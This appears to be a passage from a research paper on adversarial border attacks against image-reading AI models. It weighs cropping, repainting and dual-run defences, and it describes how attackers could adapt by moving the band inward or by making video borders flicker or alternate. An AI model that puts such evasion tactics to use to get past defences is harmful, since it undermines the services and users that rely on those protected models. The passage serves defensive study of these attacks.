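Cropping an attacked image by the width of its border removes none of the remaining photograph. If the border replaced the photograph's edge, that content was already gone, and if the attacker shrank the photograph to fit inside the border, the crop keeps the whole scene. Clean images do lose content, and they are nearly all the images a service receives. A 14-pixel crop margin corresponds to a 42-pixel strip on each side of a screenshot 1,000 pixels across, more than twice the width a 6-pixel border would hide.

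Repainting the margin keeps the picture's geometry but still loses the content there. A plain fill may also disturb the model a little, since a black border that covered none of the image lowered the accuracy of Żołna and colleagues' classifier by 3 to 4 points. Filling the margin with an image generator would look more natural but could add text or objects that were not in the original.

A defender could avoid most of the drawbacks of cropping by running the model on both the full and the cropped picture, and using the cropped answer only when the two answers differ in a way that matters. This would roughly double the running time, about the same as AVERT. It would also raise false alarms whenever the question is about something at the edge of the picture.

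This argument for cropping is geometric, and there is little measured evidence for it. AnyDoor's cropping test is weak evidence either way, because its crops probably left the border in place. Milder measures may not be enough, since slight resizing barely helped against the 4-pixel border of Żołna and colleagues.

An attacker who expects the crop can move the band inwards. A 6-pixel ring just inside a 14-pixel margin covers 6.4% of the canvas, slightly less than the original border, and cropping it out would remove 22.4% of every picture. But the ring would cross the scene, where people are more likely to notice it and where it hides more of the content.

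Video also helps the defender, because a fixed border has identical pixels in every frame while the scene moves. Software can find the border by looking for margin pixels that never change, then crop it. This loses almost nothing, because a strip that stays constant through a whole drive carries no information about the road. The same is true of legitimate constant margins, such as black bars or the edge of a car's bonnet. To avoid detection, the attacker could make the border flicker, though this would draw the viewer's eye, or train several borders and alternate between them.
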